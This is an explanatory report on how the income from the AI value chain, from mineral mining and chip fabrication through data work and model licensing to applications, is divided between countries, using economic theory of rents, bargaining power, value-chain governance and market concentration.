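# How gains from the AI value chain are divided between countries

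## The stages of the AI value chain and the ways a country can gain from them

The AI value chain is the set of activities that add value to an artificial intelligence service: mining minerals, making chips, running data centres, collecting and labelling data, training models, and turning those models into products. Firms and workers in dozens of countries take part, but they earn very different amounts. A few companies in the United States and East Asia design or make the chips and train the best-known models, while much of the routine labelling goes to low-paid workers in countries such as India, Kenya and Venezuela. How the income is divided between countries matters for development policy. It may also matter for international agreements on AI, since a government whose country gains little from the technology may see little reason to help govern it.

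Scholars draw the boundaries of the AI value chain differently. The Bennett School's *The AI Value Chain* (2025), a concept note from Cambridge, uses the OECD's list of phases, which runs from planning and design through data collection, model building and testing to deployment and monitoring. This list describes the life cycle of software. To see who gets paid, it helps to follow one service through every place involved in providing it.

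### One service from end to end

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a maize farmer in Brazil who photographs a diseased plant and sends the picture, with a question, to a chatbot on her phone. The application identifies the disease, writes a reply and can order the right chemical. Its developers may work in India, the underlying model may come from the United States, and the query may travel by undersea cable to a data centre in yet another country.

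The AI value chain starts with mining. Chips need silicon, gallium, tantalum and rare earths, among other materials, and the country that has the ore often does not process it. Gallium is a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Guinea has the world's largest bauxite reserves, but in 2022 it shipped 81.5 per cent of its bauxite to China, which produced 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2025. Tantalum comes mostly from the Democratic Republic of Congo, with much less from Rwanda and Nigeria.

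Chips and data centres provide compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea fabricate most of them. To make the most advanced chips, fabricators need a type of lithography machine that projects the circuit pattern onto the silicon. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes this type, and each machine costs at least $220 million. The finished chips go to server makers, which have plants in Asia, the United States and, increasingly, Mexico (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026).

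The servers go into data centres. By most estimates, about half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States, and China has a substantial share of the rest. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold 65 per cent of the market for cloud computing, which is the renting out of this capacity, often by the hour. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of the AI chips in public clouds that sorts countries into a "Compute North" with enough equipment to develop models, a "Compute South" with enough to run them, and a "Compute Desert" with nothing significant. Answering the farmer takes only the equipment of the Compute South, but training the model behind the answer takes that of the Compute North.

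Data generation happens alongside the other stages. People write web pages, take photographs, record speech and keep harvest records, and developers gather this material, filter it and convert it into a form a model can learn from. The training sets of leading models hold a huge number of examples from across the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so nearly every country with internet users supplies something. The maize data may have come from every country that grows maize. Most of the people who produced this material did so for their own reasons and have no contract with anyone further along the chain.

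Raw data is often not enough to train a model. Annotation is the labelling of text, images, sound or video so that a model can learn from them. For example, a worker marks which leaves show blight and which only lack nitrogen. Feedback labour begins once a model exists. Workers rate its answers, correct them, or write better answers and new tasks, and the developer uses the results in further training. Annotation and feedback labour are together called data work. In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, Tubaro (2025) also includes what she calls impersonation, in which people stand in for the software when it cannot handle an unusual case.

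Developers outsource most of their data work, much of it to places where wages are low. Tubaro's examples include Madagascar, whose workers serve French clients. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most workers find their tasks on global platforms such as Appen and Clickworker and count as independent providers. Others are employed by the kind of outsourcing companies that also run call centres. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) notes that researchers have studied this arrangement less. Wages don't determine the location of every task, because some require particular knowledge, such as knowledge of maize to grade answers about maize blight.

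In model development, a laboratory first uses large amounts of compute to train a general model on the broad data set, then adjusts it, partly with annotated examples and feedback. The largest costs at this stage are computing power and scarce specialists. Companies from the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI) and China (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent) control the largest labs. Carpinelli and colleagues name one notable exception, Mistral in France.

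Model licensing is the sale of access to a trained model. Consumers and offices buy chatbot subscriptions. A software firm such as the maker of the maize application more often pays by use, per million tokens (fragments of text, each roughly a word) that pass through the lab's programming interface. Less commonly, a lab licenses the model itself to another company, as OpenAI has done with Microsoft. These sales cross borders easily. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) reported from Anthropic's filing for a share offering that about a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. The lab does not keep all the revenue. Long (2026), writing on the same filing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, put the share of Anthropic's revenue that passed through Amazon's and Google's clouds at 47 per cent, and the two companies' cut at about 16 cents on each of those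 dollars.

Some developers can avoid the licence fee by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Over half of the more than 250 general-purpose models that companies released between 2018 and 2024 came with some form of open licence. The Indian developers could adapt one of these without paying its maker, though they would still have to pay for the chips that run it.

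The application is the only stage the farmer sees, and the one that firms in poorer countries enter most readily. The World Bank classified about 3,600 AI start-ups in low- and middle-income countries and found that 72 per cent were adapting existing technology for other businesses and 12 per cent for consumers. Fewer than 1 per cent worked on advancing AI itself, for example by building foundation models. If the application keeps the farmer's photograph to train its next version, she also becomes a supplier of training data.

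### Why the value chain is wider than the stack

Engineers usually picture the AI value chain as a stack of technical layers. The World Bank counts five (hardware, infrastructure, data, models and applications) but acknowledges that there is no agreed number. OECD analysts writing about competition use "stack" only for the physical layers: chips, data centres and cloud services, with the power and networks they need.

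The five-layer stack leaves out costs such as minerals, electricity, cooling water and labour at every level, from the crews who pour a data centre's foundations to the annotators. A single layer can also hide large differences in pay. The "data" layer, for example, covers a photograph that earned its maker nothing, a labeller's piecework and a seed company's private archive. The stack omits licensing too, because it is not a technical component, though it is how a lab earns its income.

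The World Bank uses "supply chain" and "value chain" more or less interchangeably. That does little harm when the question is who can build what, but the distinction matters more for how income is divided. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) separates studies of technical supply chains, which track how software components move and combine, from value-chain analysis in the older sense, which examines how value and labour are divided among the participants and which firms set the terms for the others. It also fairly criticises research on AI value chains for concentrating on how companies put models together and covering much less about the industries that then use them, a gap that matters for countries that mainly build applications.

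Money travels through the chain in the opposite direction from the service. The application firm pays the lab, the lab pays for compute and data work, the data-centre owner buys servers, and so on back to the mine. A stage's value added is what it sells minus what it buys from other firms, and wages, profits and taxes all come out of that. A stage can therefore have large sales but add little value. For example, a hypothetical plant that assembles a $3 million rack of servers from $2.9 million worth of parts adds $100,000.

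The stages also differ greatly in size. Tubaro quotes a market researcher's estimate that worldwide sales of human-made data services were $3.77 billion in 2024. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that the large technology companies spent $245 billion on capital expenditure that year, about 65 times as much. The comparison is crude, since some of that spending had nothing to do with AI and commercial estimates of young markets are unreliable, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

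### Five channels of gain

The most visible gain is wages, which go to miners, server assemblers, annotators, construction crews and engineers in the countries where they work. Using online job advertisements, the World Bank finds that low- and middle-income countries other than China have a larger share of the chain's medium-skill jobs, such as data entry and telecommunications, than of its jobs in cloud computing and AI development. Advertisements probably miss most work on online platforms, so these countries' jobs may be more concentrated in routine work than this comparison shows.

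A firm's profits go to its owners. Of the 17 leading listed AI companies that the World Bank tabulated at the end of 2025, eleven had their headquarters in the United States, two in China, two in South Korea, and one each in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Headquarters are only a rough guide to where the owners are, because a pension fund in Oslo or Toronto that holds Nvidia shares receives part of Nvidia's profit. Tubaro stresses that outside providers, such as data workers, contribute to AI companies' profits without a right to any of them.

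A country gains tax revenue from payrolls, sales, property and company profits. Governments often give up part of this revenue in advance, since attracting a foreign firm usually takes fiscal incentives, and the World Bank warns that these strain public finances.

Spillovers are benefits or costs beyond wages, profits and taxes. For example, an engineer may learn skills at a foreign company and then start her own. Foreign investors also bring in dollars that the country can spend on imports. Data centres accounted for more than a fifth of the world's greenfield investment (new projects built from scratch) in 2025, and Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten largest recipients. Part of that foreign exchange leaves immediately to pay for servers. Data centres also increase demand for water and electricity, which their neighbours may notice sooner than any transfer of skills.

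Finally, users gain when a service becomes cheaper or better. The Brazilian farmer may save her crop even if Brazil owns no part of the chain that helped her. The World Bank places its largest hopes on this channel. According to its *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the press release that launched the report, AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly close gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. Falling prices support this hope. Processing a million tokens with a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. OECD economists add that such gains depend on broad access to powerful and affordable tools, and therefore on competition among suppliers. The farmer may also get wrong advice from a chatbot trained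 on data about another continent's maize.

### Location against ownership

Firms from one country can own a stage of the AI value chain located in another, and the usual economic statistics treat location and ownership differently. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts the value added inside a country's borders, whoever owns the firms. Gross national income (GNI) starts from GDP, adds the wages, interest and profits that residents receive from abroad, and subtracts those that foreigners receive from the country. The two figures are close in most countries, but a foreign-owned data centre can add much more to GDP than to GNI because its profits go to foreign owners.

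Suppose an American cloud company builds a data centre in a smaller country, and the centre brings in $100 million a year in revenue from customers abroad. It buys $30 million of electricity, repairs and other services from other firms, which leaves $70 million of value added. Local staff receive $5 million of this in wages. Another $35 million covers depreciation, the yearly loss in value of the building and especially the chips. The remaining $30 million is profit, of which the host country collects $6 million through a 20 per cent tax and the owner keeps $24 million.

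| Invented data centre | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Value added, all of it in the host's GDP | 70 |
| After-tax profit of the foreign owner | −24 |
| Contribution to the host's GNI | 46 |
| Depreciation of the owner's equipment | −35 |
| Wages and taxes that stay in the host country | 11 |

Even GNI flatters the host here. It is a gross measure, so it still includes the $35 million that goes towards replacing equipment the host does not own. If a local pension fund had owned the same building, residents would have had the $24 million as well. (The $30 million of purchases also supports jobs at the power company, but statisticians count that value added there.)

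The owner has some control over where the profit appears. Suppose the local subsidiary sells all its capacity to the parent company for $75 million, and the parent resells it for $100 million. The host's GDP now rises by only $45 million, the taxable profit falls to $5 million and the tax to $1 million, although the building and the staff are the same. Economists call the price that one branch of a company charges another a transfer price. Carpinelli and colleagues say it is unclear how the location of data centres affects the revenues and profits that American companies report, and how much transfer prices distort those figures.

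At late-2025 rental prices, the owner's share would be larger than in the example. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack with 72 of Nvidia's chips cost about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and rented for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. Very little of that rent has to go to people or businesses near the data center.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines foreign control of data centres, using public information on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of the total by investment value, and 56 per cent by value among projects with a reported AI use. Domestic operators accounted for 11 per cent of value. For 36 per cent the researchers could not identify an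 operator, so all of these shares are uncertain. The study looked at which government could give orders to a data centre's operator, rather than at income. Because an operator need not own the building, the figures are at best a rough indication of where the profits go.

### Three questions about the division

A supplier earns rents when its income exceeds what it needs to stay in business, usually because others cannot easily replace it. Theory helps identify who earns them by predicting which stages are hard to enter. Company accounts show which firms have high profits, though they seldom separate AI from other business or one country from another. Trade and investment statistics cover whole countries, but export figures include the value of foreign parts and don't show who owns the exporter. Contracts and tax rules show the terms on which data and models are transferred.

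Another question is whether the countries that now supply data, labour and minerals can move into better-paid work, which economists call upgrading. Fieldwork among annotators can establish what people earn and whether anyone gets promoted, but it usually covers a few sites over a short time. Country histories cover decades. Malaysia, for example, began with assembling and testing chips, and in August 2025 a Malaysian firm launched an advanced AI chip of its own design. But countries that tried to upgrade and failed are studied less, so these histories are a biased sample. Economic models of AI use are also relevant, because a country that never upgrades might still gain overall from cheaper services. The size of that gain depends heavily on what the modeller assumes about adoption.

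The last question is whether unequal gains make governments less willing to join international arrangements on AI, or to stay in them and comply. States have few binding agreements on AI so far, so there is little direct evidence of governments leaving one over money. Negotiating records show what governments ask for, opinion surveys show what their citizens think is fair, and earlier treaties on sharing gains in other fields show how long governments kept their promises.

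## What economic theory says about which stage earns most

Economists explain the gap in earnings between stages mainly by how easily a buyer can replace a supplier. When many firms can do a job, competition pushes its price down to about what it costs, including a normal return to investors, however essential the job is. If only a few firms can do it, the price may stay far above that cost, and the excess is called rent. Suppose investors require a return of 10 per cent a year to finance a $100 million data centre. If the centre makes $30 million a year after replacing worn-out equipment, $20 million of that is rent, because the other $10 million is the return investors require.

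A high profit doesn't prove that a firm earns rent. A lab that spent heavily on training a model needs years of good profits to recover the money, and if most such labs fail, the survivors' profits have to be high enough to justify the risk. Rent can also exist without showing up as profit, because a researcher whom rivals want to hire can demand part of it as salary.

### Where rents come from

Kaplinsky (2015), in *Technological upgrading in global value chains and clusters*, a paper for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, describes rent as scarcity in the context of demand, protected by barriers to entry. Something scarce earns no rent if nobody wants it. For example, a single archive may hold the only recordings of a language with 5,000 speakers, but no developer will pay much for them unless it expects to sell to those speakers.

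Some scarcity comes from nature. If one mine can extract a tonne of ore for $30 and another for $80, and buyers want the output of both, the price has to reach $80 to keep the second mine open. The first mine then earns $50 a tonne because of its geology.

Scale economies protect a large supplier whose costs are mostly fixed. Training an AI model costs the same however many customers use it. If training costs $1 billion, a lab with 100 million customers spends $10 per customer, while a newcomer with 10 million spends $100. The newcomer can lose money at prices that are profitable for the leader, even if its model is just as good.

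Patents let the holder exclude rivals for a limited time, while know-how doesn't expire and isn't published for competitors to read. A chip fabricator that has spent years learning to keep defects down has an advantage that competitors can't quickly match just by spending more.

Switching costs let a supplier charge its existing customers more. If a hospital would have to spend $500,000 to move its records and software to another cloud, its current provider can overcharge it by nearly that much before the hospital leaves.

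Kaplinsky adds that good infrastructure, cheap finance and trained workers, which come from outside the firm and which a government can help to provide, can also raise a firm's earnings. The country keeps little of the extra earnings if the firm is foreign-owned and lightly taxed.

Kaplinsky also describes a supplier with none of these protections. In 1989 a firm in the Dominican Republic spent $150,000 on equipment and began sewing 9,000 pairs of jeans a week for the American market, at $2.18 a pair. Within a year its orders had fallen to 3,000 pairs at $1.87, which cut its weekly sales from about $19,600 to $5,600. Two months later its main buyer cancelled the contract and the firm went bankrupt. Neighbouring countries had devalued their currencies faster, so Dominican wages had become expensive by comparison.

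### Two monopolies in a row

An invented example shows how money is split between several stages that are hard to replace. Suppose an American lab has the only model that can diagnose crop disease, an Indian firm has the only application that farmers trust, and all the users are in Brazil. If the application costs P dollars, users buy Q = 100 − P subscriptions. Serving them costs nothing.

If the lab also owned the application, it would earn P × (100 − P), which is largest at a price of $50. It would sell 50 subscriptions and earn $2,500. The buyers would have been willing to pay between $50 and almost $100, so on average they value the subscription at $25 more than its price. Over 50 buyers, this gives a total users' surplus of $1,250.

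Now suppose the two companies are separate and the lab charges the Indian firm w dollars per subscription. The Indian firm earns (P − w) × (100 − P), which is largest when P is halfway between w and 100. It therefore sells (100 − w) / 2 subscriptions, and the lab earns w × (100 − w) / 2, which is largest when w = 50. The Indian firm then charges 75 and sells only 25 subscriptions. The lab earns $1,250, the Indian firm earns $625, and the users' surplus falls to $312.50.

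Both companies and the users together are worse off than under a single owner. Each seller adds a margin without counting the sales that this margin costs the other, an effect that economists call double marginalisation. Competition at either stage removes it:

| Sellers | Price to users ($) | American lab ($) | Indian firm ($) | Brazilian users ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American company owns both stages | 50 | 2,500 | 0 | 1,250 |
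| One lab, one application firm | 75 | 1,250 | 625 | 312.50 |
| One lab, many competing application firms | 50 | 2,500 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Many competing labs, one application firm | 50 | 0 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Competition at both stages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

The model and the application are equally necessary in every row, yet the lab's income ranges from nothing to $2,500. The three countries also benefit from different market conditions. India does best when its own firm has no rivals but labs compete with each other, for instance because good open-weight models are free to download. Brazil does best with competition at every stage. If the American lab launched its own farming application and drove the Indian firm out, India would lose $625 and Brazil would gain $937.50, so the two governments might well disagree about whether to stop it.

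The lab could also solve the problem by charging a flat yearly fee instead of a price per subscription. The Indian firm would then set its price at $50 and earn $2,500 before the fee. Any fee between $1,250 and $1,875 would leave both companies better off than if each added its own margin, and they would bargain over the exact amount.

The example leaves out the cost of training. If the model cost $1,500 a year to develop, the lab would lose money in the second row and wouldn't build the model unless it could agree on a flat fee. With free competition between labs, no lab would recover its training costs, so the outcome in the last row can continue only if someone else pays for the models.

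### When application firms improve the model

Application firms often add to the models they resell. They may fine-tune a general model, which means retraining it on their own specialised data so that it does a particular job better. If a lab doesn't release its model's parameters, it does the retraining on its own computers and charges the firm for it, then charges again each time the retrained model is used, which is called inference.

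Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, build a mathematical model of this arrangement with one lab and two application firms, which they compare to two makers of legal assistants that both fine-tuned OpenAI models. The lab first sets its fine-tuning fee and its inference fee. The two firms then decide how much data to prepare and submit, and each unit of data raises the quality of their product by one unit. Finally they set their prices and customers choose. Demand for a firm's product is

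d = 1 − p − θp(p − p′) + q + θq(q − q′)

where p and q are the firm's price and quality, and p′ and q′ are its rival's. The number θp measures how readily customers leave for a cheaper rival, and θq how readily they leave for a better one.

When θp rises, both firms cut their prices. In the two-monopoly example this is pure gain for the lab, because lower prices mean more use. Here the lower prices also shrink the firms' margin on every customer, so they gain less from winning customers through better quality and submit less data. The lab loses fine-tuning fees, and it also loses inference fees because a worse product attracts fewer users. Its savings on computing offset only part of these losses.

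Fiercer price competition lowers the lab's profit when θq, which measures how much customers care about differences in quality, is above a certain level, and raises it below that level. When customers care a lot about quality, application firms are eager to fine-tune and the lab can charge them a high fee for it, so the lab loses more for every unit of data they hold back. Application firms can even earn more when price competition intensifies, because the lab cuts its fine-tuning fee, and sometimes its inference fee, so that they keep supplying data.

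Competition over quality always raises the lab's profit and lowers the application firms' profits, because the firms spend more on fine-tuning to keep up with each other and the lab raises its fee. Cheaper computing always helps the lab and consumers, but when computing is expensive to begin with, a fall in its cost lowers the application firms' profits. The firms have to pay to prepare more data for fine-tuning, and their better products raise demand so much that the lab can charge more for inference.

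The model has no countries, but they are easy to add. If a government subsidised the computing that a foreign lab uses to fine-tune models for local firms, the lab's profit would always rise, while the local firms might earn less. The results give the direction of such effects but not their size, because Qian and colleagues did not fit their equations to a real market. They also depend on there being only one lab. An application firm that can fine-tune an open-weight model on rented chips would not have to accept the lab's fees.

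### Why data and data work earn little

Data workers are as necessary to many AI systems as the lab is to the farming application, but they have many substitutes. Suppose labels for a batch of images are worth $100 to a lab, and a company in Nairobi can produce them for $20 and one in Cairo for $22. The lab can get the labels from Nairobi for just under $22, and the $100 has no effect on the price. If the Nairobi company were the only one that could do the job, the price might be anywhere between $20 and $100.

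Suppose Kenya raises its minimum wage and the Nairobi company's cost rises to $25. The work moves to Cairo, and the Kenyan workers lose their jobs instead of getting a raise. If both countries adopted a wage floor, this would not happen unless a third country stayed out.

Tasks are easy to move because the work arrives and leaves over the internet. In *Where does AI come from?*, a study of data work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) add that outside workers have no right to an AI company's profits and little power to bargain for a share of them. They expect this to hold for both employees of outsourcing companies and freelancers on platforms. The study draws on *Outsourcing Economics* (2013), in which the economists Will Milberg and Deborah Winkler argue that large buyers deliberately encourage competition among suppliers and let them build more capacity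 than the buyers need. A supplier with idle staff will accept a lower price.

Some work is harder to move. French clients want French speakers, which limits the choice of suppliers, although several African countries can still compete. Clients with confidential data avoid open platforms, and work that depends more on quality than volume favours longer relationships in which supplier and client solve problems together. A team that a client has trained has some bargaining power, because replacing it takes time and money. Theory therefore predicts better terms for a doctor who grades medical answers than for someone who draws boxes around cars, since few people can replace the doctor. The lab's greater need for correct medical answers improves the doctor's terms only because of that scarcity.

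Another weakness of data as a source of income is that selling them doesn't use them up. Suppose five countries each have a million photographs of diseased maize, and a lab needs only one of the collections to make its model worth $10 million more. Each country can supply a copy at almost no cost, so each would rather accept a small sum than lose the contract. The price therefore falls towards zero, even though the lab gains $10 million. If the five sold jointly, they could ask for most of that gain, but each would be tempted to sell separately for a little less.

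The owner of a data collection that nobody can match is in a much stronger position than the owner of a typical web page, because developers have billions of other pages to choose from. Thomson Reuters put 4,000 hours of work by lawyers, other specialists and engineers into preparing 30,000 legal questions for fine-tuning, according to a report that Qian and colleagues cite. It used the result in its own product rather than selling it to the lab. Hospital records from a country with a single national health system might have similar value, as long as the government controls access to them.

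### The smiling curve

Around 1992 Stan Shih, the founder of the Taiwanese computer maker Acer, drew a graph of the value added at each stage of making a personal computer, from research and design on the left, through assembly, to branding and marketing on the right. The line was high at both ends and low in the middle, like a smile. Shih used it to argue that Acer should move out of assembly.

The iPhone 4 became the standard illustration. Each phone left China at a price of $179 and sold in the United States for just under $500. Kaplinsky reports that $80 of the $179 paid for South Korean components and only $6.50 was value added in China. These figures trace the parts back only one step, so they leave out any Chinese inputs in the Korean components, but Kaplinsky doubts that this changes the basic picture.

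The smile curve describes the result of competition without explaining it. *Exploring the relationship between upgrading and capturing profits from GVC participation* (Choksy, 2017) gives the usual explanation, which is that competition among suppliers reduces what they earn from production, so the profitable activities tend to lie outside it. This explanation does not apply where production is hard to enter. Few companies can fabricate advanced chips, for example, although this is manufacturing and sits in the middle of the chain. Almost anyone can collect data, which comes near the beginning, where the curve is supposed to be high. For AI, the number of suppliers who could take over a stage is a better guide to its profits than its position on the curve.

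### Who sets the terms

In many chains one firm, the lead firm, decides what the others make, to what standard and at what price. It may own no factories. Kaplinsky distinguishes chains led by buyers, such as Walmart and Nike, from chains led by holders of a core technology, such as Intel. The AI value chain has both kinds of lead firm. Labs buy data work much as Nike buys shoes, while a chip designer leads through technology its customers need.

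The sociologist Gary Gereffi, with John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon, proposed a more detailed scheme in *The governance of global value chains* (2005). It distinguishes five kinds of governance by how complicated the buyer's requirements are, whether the buyer can put them into written instructions, and whether the supplier can carry them out without help. The AI examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

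| Kind of governance | Complicated requirements? | Can the buyer write them down? | Can the supplier manage alone? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | No | Yes | Yes | Simple labelling tasks on an open platform |
| Modular | Yes | Yes | Yes | A fabricator making chips from a customer's finished design |
| Relational | Yes | No | Yes | A lab and a team of doctors working out how to grade medical answers |
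| Captive | Yes | Yes | No | An annotation company using its only client's software and manuals |
| Hierarchy | Yes | No | No | A lab training and employing its own labellers |

These arrangements affect how the two sides divide the rents. In a relational chain, each side would struggle to replace the other, so they have to share. A captive supplier has invested in skills and equipment that suit one client, and that client can push the price down until the supplier is barely willing to continue. Written instructions can change the arrangement. Once the doctors and the lab have turned their judgement into a detailed grading manual, the lab can hire someone cheaper to follow it.

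Selwyn (2016), in *Global Value Chains or Global Poverty Chains?*, objects that the scheme explains governance only by the cost of coordinating work and ignores the lead firm's desire for profit. The objection has some force, since a supplier may be captive because it lacks skills, as the scheme assumes, or because the buyer prevents it from acquiring them. In Kaplinsky's account, IKEA limits its furniture suppliers to improving their production methods and constantly looks for alternative suppliers, while keeping the brand and the shops for itself.

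### Four ways to upgrade

John Humphrey and Hubert Schmitz of the Institute of Development Studies in Brighton named four kinds of upgrading, and an annotation company could try any of them:

- In process upgrading it does the same work more efficiently, for example by using software that draws a first set of labels for workers to correct.
- In product upgrading it sells something more demanding, such as the grading of legal answers instead of the labelling of street scenes.
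- In functional upgrading it takes on a different role, such as designing whole data sets or building its own applications.
- In chain upgrading it uses its skills in another industry, such as software testing.

A supplier keeps the gain from upgrading only while competitors can't copy it. An annotation company with software that halves its labour cost can keep the saving until its rivals all have the same software, after which the saving goes to clients through lower prices. Kaplinsky therefore says that suppliers must improve faster than their rivals. A country whose suppliers improve without doing so may end up doing more work for less income, which he calls immiserising growth.

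Humphrey and Schmitz's *Governance and upgrading* (2000) concludes that a strong buyer that directs its suppliers helps them improve their products and processes quickly, but holds them back from design and marketing. The buyer gains from cheaper and better supplies, but not from a new competitor. Their 2002 paper, *How Does Insertion in Global Value Chains Affect Upgrading in Industrial Clusters?*, focuses particularly on firms in developing countries that sell to large global buyers. An annotation company that works for a handful of AI labs is in much the same position.

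### Two readings of global value chains

According to the optimistic view, a poor country gains from joining a global value chain (GVC) even if it starts at the bottom. It can export without first building a whole industry, and it can specialise in the tasks it does best while its firms learn better methods from foreign clients. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2020* says that "GVCs boost incomes, create better jobs and reduce poverty", a sentence that *Oligopoly-driven development* (Selwyn and Leyden, 2021) quotes and criticises.

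Foster-McGregor and Zhu (2025) report in *Technology, Productivity and Inclusive Growth Through Global Value Chains* that between 2007 and 2018 labour productivity grew faster in economies that participated more in value chains, probably because they adopted better technology. Other research they summarise found the largest benefits in economies furthest behind the leaders. Supplying inputs for other countries' exports helped countries catch up faster, even at low levels of participation. An annotation company does this when it labels data for an American chatbot sold abroad. Importing parts to assemble them helped only after a country had reached a higher level of participation.

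The critics doubt that lead firms allow much of this learning. Selwyn and Leyden argue that the World Bank relies on the theory of comparative advantage, in which many anonymous buyers and sellers trade on equal terms, to explain chains in which a few large firms coordinate many small ones. They follow Milberg and Winkler in saying that what matters for development is the chance to move into better activities, and that lead firms organise their chains to capture value for themselves. They add that only 34 of the 146 countries in the World Bank's own survey moved up to a more advanced type of participation between 1990 and 2015.

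Selwyn proposes the name "global poverty chains". He argues that many workers at supplier firms earn more than the World Bank's poverty line but can't meet their basic needs without long overtime, so jobs in a chain can keep them in poverty.

Optimists answer that the workers have chosen the best job available. Selwyn quotes the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who called sweatshops the first rung on the ladder out of extreme poverty, and the journalist Martin Wolf, who wrote that Chinese workers exploit multinational companies for better pay just as the companies exploit them for profit. Selwyn replies that a worker may gain from a contract and still be exploited, because the employer can use the worker's lack of alternatives to pay less than it costs to live.

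Much of the disagreement is about what to compare. In the two-monopoly example, everyone is better off than with no application, but the division is still very unequal. Sachs compares workers' pay with what they would earn elsewhere, while Selwyn looks at how the chain's income is divided. Annotators can earn more than they would elsewhere even if labs keep most of the money, so evidence for one view doesn't refute the other. The two sides do disagree about one fact, whether suppliers learn enough to leave the bottom of the chain.

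The aggregate evidence on that question is weak on both sides. The count of 34 countries does not show whether the other 112 failed because of their place in value chains, or because of wars, bad policies or too little participation. Foster-McGregor and Zhu find that middle-income countries have roughly doubled their average income relative to rich countries since 1990, while low-income countries have not caught up at all. But they group countries by their income in 2023, so a country that grew out of poverty doesn't count as a low-income success. They conclude that the gains depend on a country's capacity to absorb technology, which is part of the critics' case. Herr and Dünhaupt's *Global Value Chains in Economic Development* takes a middle position, arguing that chains help poor countries to industrialise and sometimes to improve their products and processes, but do not by themselves bring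 them close to rich countries' incomes.

### What the theories predict

If replaceability determines earnings, company accounts should show high returns in chip design, advanced fabrication and lithography, and low returns in server assembly and routine annotation. The high returns should last for years, since a short boom could reflect a shortage that new factories will end. Returns at AI labs are harder to predict because labs have large fixed costs and face competition from open-weight models. They could have enormous sales and still earn little or no rent.

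Economic theory predicts that trade statistics will show some countries exporting a great deal of AI equipment but keeping little of its value, as China did with the iPhone. It also predicts that contracts will pay owners of data that no one else has, but pay owners of ordinary web pages little or nothing unless the law gives them a right to refuse or they sell jointly. A lab with a strong position over its customers is expected to try to combine flat fees with low charges for each use.

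Fieldwork can test the theory of bargaining power. If the theory is right, pay for routine data work should follow local wages rather than the lab's revenue, and clients should move the work when those wages rise. Workers with rare knowledge should earn more. If the optimists are right, clients should also give experienced annotators and their employers harder and better-paid work over time.

If the critics are right, country histories should contain many examples of process and product upgrading and fewer of functional upgrading, especially where suppliers depended on one or two powerful buyers. Countries that did move into design or branding should turn out to have had something besides their clients' goodwill, such as a large home market, several competing buyers or a government that paid for the learning. Many cases of suppliers taking over their clients' functions with the clients' help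 would be evidence against this view.

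## Market shares and company accounts

If a supplier's earnings depend on how hard it is to replace, the stages of the AI value chain with the fewest suppliers should be the most profitable. Market shares show roughly how much choice buyers have, and company accounts show what suppliers earn. The two only partly match. Nvidia has few rivals and makes very large profits, but the firms and countries with the highest market shares do not earn the most.

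### How concentrated each stage is

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. If four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index is 3,000. Four equal companies would score 2,500 and a monopolist 10,000. If the largest company bought the smallest, the index would rise to 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for the original four. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

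*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a working paper on supply-chain chokepoints and industrial policy, places most stages of the AI stack on this scale, using figures as of July 2026.

| Stage | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% for the top firm | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 |
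| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip | about 57% for the top firm | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 100% for ASML | about 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99% for China | 9,804 |

Most of these figures are minimums because Akimitsu leaves small suppliers out of the sum of squares where a source groups them together. Packaging therefore scores 8,100, the square of TSMC's 90 per cent share, regardless of how the other suppliers divide the remaining 10 per cent. For AI chips Akimitsu gives only one firm's share, 86 per cent, which alone would add about 7,400 to the sum.

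Akimitsu concludes that regulators and scholars focus on the wrong part of the AI value chain. They study the labs, where concentration is lowest, while the most concentrated stages are under foreign or state control, where American competition law can't reach them.

The score for models is the least reliable number in the table, though. It describes a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many labs' models. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's activity that month. A cheap model can answer many requests and bring in little money, and questions that subscribers type directly into ChatGPT don't pass through OpenRouter. An index of the labs' revenue would probably be much higher. The cloud score covers all cloud services, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

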